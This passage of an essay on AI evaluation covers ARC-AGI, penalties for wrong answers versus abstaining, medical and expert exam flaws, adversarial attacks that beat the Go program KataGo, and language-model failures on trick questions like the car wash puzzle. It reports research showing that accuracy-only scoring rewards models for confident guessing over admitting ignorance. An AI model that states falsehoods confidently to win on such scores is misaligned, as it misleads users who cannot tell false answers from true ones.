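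The sceptical interpretation is that developers fill one hole at a time. Models with a general ability to handle new problems should do fairly well on each new version from the start, but these models did not. The released o3 solved about half of ARC-AGI-1 but less than 3 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. At the end of 2025 the best system solved 54 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, but no model scored above 0.5 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 appeared a few months later.

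Those first scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. Each new version was also harder for people, at least in the time it took, and the designers were looking for tasks that were difficult for AI. The lost reasoning and the squaring of efficiency also lowered the first scores on ARC-AGI-3. Even so, such low scores are hard to reconcile with a general ability that carries over easily to a new format.

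Very small models also support the sceptics. TRM, which has only 7 million parameters, solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, but it can't hold a conversation or write a program. Evidently a system can be good at these puzzles without being intelligent in any broad sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry, that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Chollet's definition avoids this problem by averaging over a whole range of tasks, most of which would defeat a system that solves only grid puzzles, but the benchmark itself tests only those puzzles.

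The most plausible conclusion is that models did get much better at working out unfamiliar rules, but mainly within formats that resembled their training. How far this improvement extends is uncertain. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes checking this more directly on ARC-AGI-1 by testing whether a model that has solved a puzzle can apply the same rule in closely related tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls Astra impressive but says the key question is how robust its ability is. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world work, where no program can check the answers.

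### A benchmark that is meant to move

Any fixed definition of intelligence, including Chollet's, gives developers something to optimise. He suggested that researchers could use a computable approximation of his formula as their objective. He thought this safer than optimising for skill, because the formula penalises heavy practice. But people can only optimise the approximation, and developers found a way to practise for ARC-AGI-1, which was also supposed to penalise practice.

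The definition may also be incomplete. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all intelligence is. Chollet offered his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only true one.

Chollet's answer to optimization is to treat each version of the benchmark as temporary. The organisers describe the gap between AI and people as a moving target, and they design a new version when developers have closed the gap on the old one. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

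This is a good answer to the objection that developers will eventually beat any fixed test, because it is much harder to prepare for a test that nobody has designed yet. But each version is most informative when it is new, and later scores on it deserve less trust. Scores on different versions also aren't comparable, so a fall from 54 per cent to 0.5 per cent doesn't mean that AI got worse.

Chollet's criterion also depends on how well the designers search for tasks. If they fail to find one that is easy for humans but defeats AI, there may be none left, or they may have looked only among tasks that fit on a grid and that a program can mark. Newer versions are also lasting less time. The first lasted five years, while Astra nearly saturated the third in under six months with the adapter. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Most people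 would find such tasks difficult too, so the new version may no longer test what is easy for humans.

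## Tests of factual knowledge: guessing, answer options and hard exams

ARC-AGI's designers tried to keep knowledge out of their test, but most school exams and many AI benchmarks measure it on purpose. The best known of these benchmarks is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions with four options each in 57 subjects, from law to physics. Such questions are easy to mark, but most examiners give zero for both a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know".

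### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rule helps explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so answering is better if the model has any chance of being right. On MMLU, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, even a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average.

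Two models might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One admits ignorance on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance could still score below an answer containing errors.

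Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A guesser with a 50 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point, and should say "I don't know".

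Examiners have long used such penalties. The SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams still do. On a four-option question, a penalty of a third of a point makes a blind guess worth zero on average. Kalai and colleagues add that the examiner should state the penalty in the question. Otherwise a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty, and its score will depend partly on whether its usual level of caution happens to be suitable.

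### What models do when they are unsure

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions with no answer options. It grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible while minimizing wrong answers. But companies have often quoted only the percentage correct.

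In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the model with slightly higher accuracy also gave far more wrong answers. The company's o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and only 26 per cent incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half of the questions.

The older model might still have known a little more. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) checked this by running both models again, with and without an instruction to always make their best guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and o4-mini got 20.6 per cent. With it, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent and o4-mini got 20.2 per cent, so the older model's lead had come entirely from its willingness to guess.

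Abstaining also made sense for GPT-5-mini. The instruction made it answer another 62 per cent of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 6 percentage points, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right. Without the instruction, 43 per cent of its answers were right.

Kalai and colleagues also tested four larger models. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns subtract one point for each wrong answer.

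| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 7 | 14 |

GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points on correct answers, but falls slightly behind it when wrong answers are penalized. When the researchers told the models about the penalty, every score rose and GPT-5 moved ahead again. So the models could have withheld some of their wrong answers if they had known the rule. But they still answered too many questions. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, and would have done better by refusing every question.

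The researchers then tried to reduce errors by having the model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28 per cent to 9, but its correct answers also fell, from 71 per cent to 61. Most users would probably accept losing ten correct answers per hundred questions to avoid nineteen false ones, but a company competing on the percentage correct would not.

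This is good evidence that ordinary scoring rewards the wrong choice, but weaker evidence that scoring is why models make things up, because none of these experiments compared models trained under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also describe an earlier cause, which arises when a language model first learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, and some of these appear in the training text only once, as when a person is known only from an obituary. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the model's rate of false answers to questions about such patternless facts will be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

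Gaps in factual knowledge are easier to explain than gaps in reasoning. Models rarely get a capital city wrong, because the training text mentions each capital many times, and they are much less reliable on obscure details. One exception is that models have often invented references to books and articles, although a publication's title usually appears in several places.

### Tests that penalize wrong answers

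In November 2025 the company Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark with a built-in penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The models cannot search the web, and their instructions tell them to abstain unless they are confident. With c correct and i incorrect answers out of n questions, the score is

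100 × (c − i) / n,

which is the same as a penalty of one point, or a threshold of 50 per cent.

The table shows four of the 36 models at launch. The researchers also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Some figures are calculated from others and are approximate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
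| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score. Only three models scored above zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this oddity. It matters little at the top of the ranking, because abstaining alone cannot raise a score above zero.

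The hallucination rate is a worse target than the score. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate looks excellent, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. A developer could reduce the rate to zero by training a model to refuse every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines most questions, has the third-lowest rate in the current results.

Scores have risen sharply since the launch. In Artificial Analysis' results from earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57 per cent correct, but it scored 20 to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 33. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, with 79 per cent correct and a score of 67. The change in questions lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is probably larger than these numbers show.

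Judging by its two figures, Fable 5.2 answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, far fewer than GPT-5's 49 per cent. But those wrong answers still make up more than half of the questions it did not get right. For two of Google's Gemini 4 models, that share is only 4 per cent. So Fable 5.2 leads mainly because it knows more, and a user who cares most about avoiding false answers might reasonably choose a lower-ranked model. A threshold of 50 per cent is a compromise, since it is too lenient for drug doses and too strict for brainstorming.

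### Answer options in medical exams

Multiple-choice questions add another difficulty, because the options contain information. A pupil who can't recall a disease may recognise its name in a list, or rule out three options and choose the fourth. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has ten options instead of four. This lowers the average score for blind guessing from 25 per cent to 10 per cent, but a model can still recognise the right answer.

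Medical exams are useful for studying this effect because models do extremely well on them. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 answered 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.2 per cent right, GPT-5 96.3, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1 and Grok 4 95.6. The differences were not statistically significant, so the exam is saturated. However, three of the four models did worse on questions with images.

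Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how much models depend on the answer options. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In one question, the right response to the patient had been "Reassurance", and a model now had to reject every treatment listed. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed 68 of them.

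DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on those 68 questions fell from 93 to 84 per cent, o3-mini's from 96 to 79, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81 to 43. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, but the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much.

A model that reasoned through the case could still do worse on the altered version, contrary to what Bedi and colleagues argue, because choosing "None of the other answers" requires being sure that every other option is wrong. In the original, it was enough to see that one option was better than the rest. Exam questions often ask for the best next step, and when that step is missing, the second best can look acceptable. That may be why 32 of the 100 altered questions were left out of the test. Doctors would probably lose marks too, but the study did not test any.

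Even so, a slightly harder format can't easily explain Llama's 38-point loss. Its original score depended heavily on seeing the expected answer in the list. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost much less. All six models are now old, and current models reason far better, so they would probably lose less too. The study is better evidence about multiple-choice scores than about the medical ability of today's models.

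### From exam questions to patients

Medical exam questions are also easier to answer than real patients' questions because a doctor has already picked out the relevant symptoms and described them in the right terms. Patients have to do this themselves, and then decide what to do with the reply.

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, measured how much this matters with a randomized experiment. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Each person could use one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or was in a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

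| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. The models had the knowledge, but much of it did not make it into the users' answers. Users left out important symptoms, and when the models offered several possibilities, they did not reliably pick the right one.

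The participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully. The three models date from 2024, and a better chatbot might close much of the gap by asking about missing symptoms and giving clearer advice. Higher exam scores would not be evidence that the gap had closed, because the models in this study could already name the right condition almost every time when they worked alone. OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to a test of this, with 5,000 health conversations that graders mark against criteria written by doctors, but no patient has to understand the model's reply and act on it.

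### An exam made of questions that models failed

By 2024 MMLU was close to saturated. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded with a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 questions in dozens of fields, written by experts around the world. Each submitted question first went to several leading models, and only the questions those models got wrong went on to human reviewers. The first published scores were all below 10 per cent.

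Those scores mostly reflect how the questions were selected, though many people took them as a measure of how far AI was from expert knowledge. If an examiner makes an exam from only the questions a pupil got wrong and gives it to the same pupil, the score will be close to zero however much the pupil knows. A model's score won't be exactly zero, because its answers vary. A question that the model answers correctly one time in four has a three-quarters chance of being selected, and the model will still have a one-in-four chance of answering it correctly on the exam.

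The selection also favours models that the examiners did not use as a filter. Suppose two models can each answer 80 per cent of a large pool of questions, and their failures are unrelated. On an exam made of the first model's failures, the first model scores zero and the second 80 per cent, although they do equally well on the full pool. Real models fail on many of the same questions, and Phan and colleagues filtered with several models, so the actual advantage is much smaller. Still, some of the early rise in scores probably came from new models failing on different questions, not just fewer.

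A filter of this kind also lets through faulty questions. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80 per cent of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and none of the 50 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5 per cent to 50 out of 240, or 21 per cent. With better models the share is higher still, because fewer sound questions survive.

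### Checking the answer key

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 per cent of the actual exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, several models attempted it eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the unsettled questions were in fields such as engineering and the humanities, where the experts found answers hard to verify.

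One faulty question concerned a technique for speeding up language models, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asked what share of proposals the target would accept if the same model played both roles. The answer key gave a figure below 100 per cent, on the grounds that small rounding differences in the hardware would cause some rejections. In theory the answer is 100 per cent. A model that understood the technique would have been marked wrong, and the question would have seemed too hard for it.

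Many of the 1,143 corrections changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on a model's score, so it doesn't follow that 46 per cent of the answers were wrong. The table compares scores on the text-only questions before and after correction. The last two columns cover only those where the researchers changed the question itself or the final answer.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
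|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points on the whole exam, which implies that about a quarter of the questions were changed. The other models' gains imply a similar share. Some changes only fixed notation or unclear wording, so the share of questions with wrong answers is lower than a quarter.

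The corrected questions were also easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 solved 52.5 per cent of them, but only about 40 per cent of the questions the researchers had left unchanged. This is what one would expect if some fairly ordinary questions had passed the filter because their answer keys were wrong.

The corrections may favour the models. Zhai and colleagues used models to help find suspicious questions, and a reviewer who sees eight attempts produce the same answer may be inclined to accept it. Alibaba also had its own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, in the comparison, although that model gained no more than its competitors. But human experts made the final decisions, and FutureHouse had independently found a similar problem in chemistry and biology, so most of the corrections are probably right.

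Correcting the faulty questions barely changed the ranking of the seven models with published results, but the errors had distorted how overconfident the models looked. Models taking this exam state their confidence in each answer, and a model that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after correction.

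Scores have continued to rise. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 53 per cent on the original exam. The model refused to answer 9 per cent of the questions, so it solved about 58 per cent of those it attempted. Artificial Analysis now runs HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half testing reasoning.

Fable 5's refusals came from Anthropic's safety policies, not from ignorance, and how an examiner scores them can greatly change the result. When Fable 5 refused a question on GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions from GPQA, the testing company Vals AI gave that question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The combined score was 93 per cent, the second highest on the list. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 56 per cent, which ranked 94th. Neither figure measures what Fable 5 knows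 about science, because the first includes another model's answers and the second treats a refusal as a lack of knowledge.

### What a high score establishes

Despite these faults, scores on knowledge tests are among the harder benchmark scores to raise without increasing the model's knowledge. Learning one fact seldom teaches a model another, so training it on a few topics will do little to raise its score on a test that covers thousands of unrelated ones. If the questions are also secret, a developer who wants a better score has to teach the model more facts across the whole range of topics. Defenders of school accountability had this kind of test in mind when they argued that teaching to a good test amounts to teaching the subject.

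AA-Omniscience comes fairly close to it. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the others private. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the two parts correlated at 0.991 and averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there is no sign of contamination. The comparison can't rule out extra training on the 42 topics, but such training would give a model real knowledge of subjects like law and medicine.

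The lack of answer options also helps, because nobody gets 79 per cent of obscure names, dates and numbers right by guessing. The score also implies that at most about a fifth of the current answer key can be wrong, since a model will seldom match a wrong answer. That limit is useful because Artificial Analysis built the test with an AI agent and used models to filter out easy questions, as Humanity's Last Exam did.

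A score of 53 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam is similarly impressive. The exam covers so many specialised fields that no single person could come close to that score, and its errors mostly lower the scores of models that know the right answer. We can fairly conclude that the best models have broader academic knowledge than any person.

A single score makes that breadth look more complete than it is. When Jackson and colleagues divided their results by field, models from three companies led in the six areas, so the best model overall may be the wrong choice for a lawyer or a programmer. Like a pupil's pass mark, the score doesn't show where the gaps are. Someone who asks Fable 5.2 a question as hard as those in the test has about a one in eight chance of getting a false answer, and usually can't tell from the answer itself whether it is false.

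## Failures on easy tasks: Go programs and language models

A system's failure at a task much easier than those it normally does well is more surprising than a gap in its factual knowledge. One of the best-documented cases comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

KataGo, a free Go program, is far stronger than any human. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself. However, a program that loses to amateurs could beat KataGo almost every time.

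### An opponent trained to find weaknesses

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built this opponent, which they call an adversary, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started out untrained, the researchers first had it play early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

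Their first adversary beat KataGo, playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and it won all 1,000 games against that adversary. They trained a second adversary against this protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

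When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best professionals, the second adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Its moves work only against an opponent that misjudges rings, and an amateur can see the threat and defend. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone.

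No one could have learned this from KataGo's rating. Rating systems like Chatbot Arena's give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. Suppose an amateur beats the adversary at odds of ten to one, a lead of 400 points, and KataGo beats the amateur at odds of 10,000 to one, a lead of 1,600. KataGo is then rated 2,000 points above the adversary, which would be expected to win about one game in 100,000. No three ratings can describe players who beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

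A rating also reflects only the positions that opponents create. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. If ordinary games almost never contain a large ring under attack, how well KataGo handles such rings will barely affect its rating.

### Repairing the hole

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47 per cent of games by using a slightly different ring.

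Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. In the first, an adversary found an attack and KataGo trained against it, for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often the newly trained adversaries won with ring attacks.

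| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs to KataGo helped. The unrepaired version lost 82 per cent of games even when it searched a million positions per move, while the repaired versions lost 56 or 42 per cent at 65,536. But each repair worked much better against the attacks used in its training than against new ones. To people, the various rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but the networks did not apply what they had learned about one ring to the others. Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo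 pointlessly gives away two stones.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the type of network was the cause, because it might evaluate whether stones are safe using only their surroundings. The vision transformer's losses are evidence against this. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so neither side learns to exploit it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a program another way. The newest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

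### Letters and decimals

Language models have failed at simpler tasks. In 2024 chatbots became notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. The usual explanation is that a model receives numbers instead of letters. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. A model might receive one number for "straw" and another for "berry", and neither shows how the piece is spelled, so the model has to learn spellings indirectly, from text that discusses them.

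This makes counting letters harder for a model than for a reader who can see them. But it can't be the whole cause, because models of that time could often spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

The other famous error of 2024 was the claim that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and its cause is less certain. Models often receive the digits after the point as a separate token, so they may be comparing 11 with 9. The error could also come from the training text, where version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 9. If version numbers cause the error, it should become rarer when the question is clearly about prices or lengths.

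The leading models of late 2026 can work through a problem before answering, so they very probably get both questions right. But a correct answer proves little, because both questions have been widely discussed online since 2024. A better test would ask about the letters in an invented word, or whether 7.35 is bigger than 7.8.

### Walk or drive to the car wash

In February 2026 another question spread online: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? You should drive, because the car has to be there, but most chatbots answered "walk". In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models were right every time, and 33 were wrong every time.

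The obvious explanation is that models have learned to recommend walking for short distances, and this habit outweighs the unstated need for the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven open-weight models. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

where p is the probability the model gives each answer. A positive s means the model favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on distance.

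A model that understood the problem would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, s fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. The need for the car counted as one consideration among others. In six of the models, it did not outweigh the preference for walking short distances, so they favoured walking until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

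The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout, but only because it had little preference for walking anywhere. Its s was just 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away. Needing the car lowered s by about 2.5, to −1.6, or odds of about five to one for driving. In Wunderlich's test, which also required a reason, the same model was right only once in ten attempts.

The models don't seem to lack the necessary knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the question wrong in all 20 attempts, but answered correctly in 85 per cent when instructions made it state the situation and the task first. The instructions did not mention that the car had to be there. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), such instructions worked every time on their own, but in at most 30 per cent of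 attempts when they were part of a longer prompt.

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow methods from the study of babies and animals. She cites a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Psychologists detect such mistakes by changing one detail and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

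Li and colleagues did this with 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one question of each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the convenient choice. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement, for instance by replacing a couch with a lamp a person can easily carry. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the more cautious option, such as driving.

| | Requirement applies (cautious option is right) | Requirement removed (cautious option is wrong) |
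|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect on the first versions alone, but it was too cautious on almost a fifth of the second versions. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

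Li and colleagues tested these ten models as they stood in July 2026 and found that they still had the original weakness. The models averaged 73 per cent when something had to be at the destination, as the car does, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for other kinds of requirement. They said "drive" only 46 per cent of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car.

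Other results look much worse. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers to prompt calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 14.4 per cent. But Wu and colleagues had rewritten the requests until a strong model failed them, much as Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that models got wrong. The researchers say the benchmark doesn't estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

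The evidence for newer models is less direct. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of trick questions and everyday situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, its makers meant it to be hard for models and fairly easy for people. Tabbit reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5. People scored 83.7 per cent, but that figure comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so it has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, and the models and people are roughly level. The best models have probably become much better at questions like the car wash one, but an average score can't show that this particular hole has closed.

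### Where holes come from

Splitting text into tokens can explain only failures that involve spelling or digits. A larger model still receives the same tokens, although it may learn how more of them are spelled. Writing a word out letter by letter avoids the problem for any word, so these failures should all disappear at once.

Uneven training data is a more general explanation. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, demonstrated this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame into order. He trained a small language model on a million solutions to randomly scrambled puzzles, and it solved all but two of 3,000 new ones. But when he gave it a puzzle one move from completion, it made several moves and then tried an impossible one. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved. The model had given its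 first wrong moves a probability above 97 per cent.

Only about one random arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. The million training puzzles would contain a third of one on average, so the model had probably never seen a solution that started from such an arrangement. Ten times as much data of the same kind would contain only about three. If uneven data is the cause, more of the same data would close common holes first and rare ones very slowly, but adding a few thousand easy puzzles would probably close this one quickly.

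Bhatia's demonstration is convincing for this small model because he controlled all the training data. Large language models learn from far more varied text, and outsiders can rarely check what it leaves out. But people seldom write down that a car must be at the car wash, since everyone knows it, so the same explanation may well apply to large models.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could make the unevenness worse. Karpathy's account implies rapid progress in mathematics and coding, and more such training would widen the gap with other tasks unless the skills transfer. Some skills do seem to transfer, since Wu and colleagues found that models with better general reasoning usually avoided more of the researchers' traps. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one exception, avoiding 14.4 per cent of them, while the company's much older R1 avoided 23.8 per cent.

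Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing". Her essay links the unevenness to how models learn. People explore the world and act in it, while a language model mostly learns to predict text. On this view, larger models would still have holes wherever their training doesn't reach, and repairing one would do little to fix the others. The KataGo experiments fit this prediction well, since training on one ring only partly protected the program against another.

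But poor generalization describes the problem more than it explains it. Models can sometimes generalize, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that to fill a hole in a model's abilities, developers often have to laboriously collect or generate data for the task, or build many simulated environments to train it in. He calls this progress piecemeal and notes that people generalize further from far less text. He still expects many such improvements, together with the limited generalization that models do show, to keep progress rapid.

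How long this takes depends on how many separate holes there are. One commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) compares benchmark tasks to tiny islands in an ocean of tasks that people can do. On this view, training for a famous benchmark only adds one more island. The post's author replies that models learn whole categories of problem, of which there may be only a few dozen. For example, a model that learns to write can also write poetry.

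The evidence partly supports each of them. Step-by-step reasoning improved models on many kinds of question at once, including some that nobody had trained them for. But KataGo's developers had to deal with one variant of an attack after another, and the car wash weakness remained in models that did very well on other unstated requirements. New general methods will probably close many holes together, but developers will have to repair the rest separately, after someone has found each one.

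### People have holes too

Humans also fail at easy tasks. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still seem to differ to someone who has measured them. People also make predictable errors in reasoning. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

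People also get the car wash question wrong. Wunderlich had 10,000 people answer it on an online platform, and only 71.5 per cent said "drive". Some of the others probably made the same mistake as the models. Some may have pressed a button without reading, but for random answers alone to account for the 28.5 per cent who were wrong, 57 per cent of people would have had to press at random, which seems too many.

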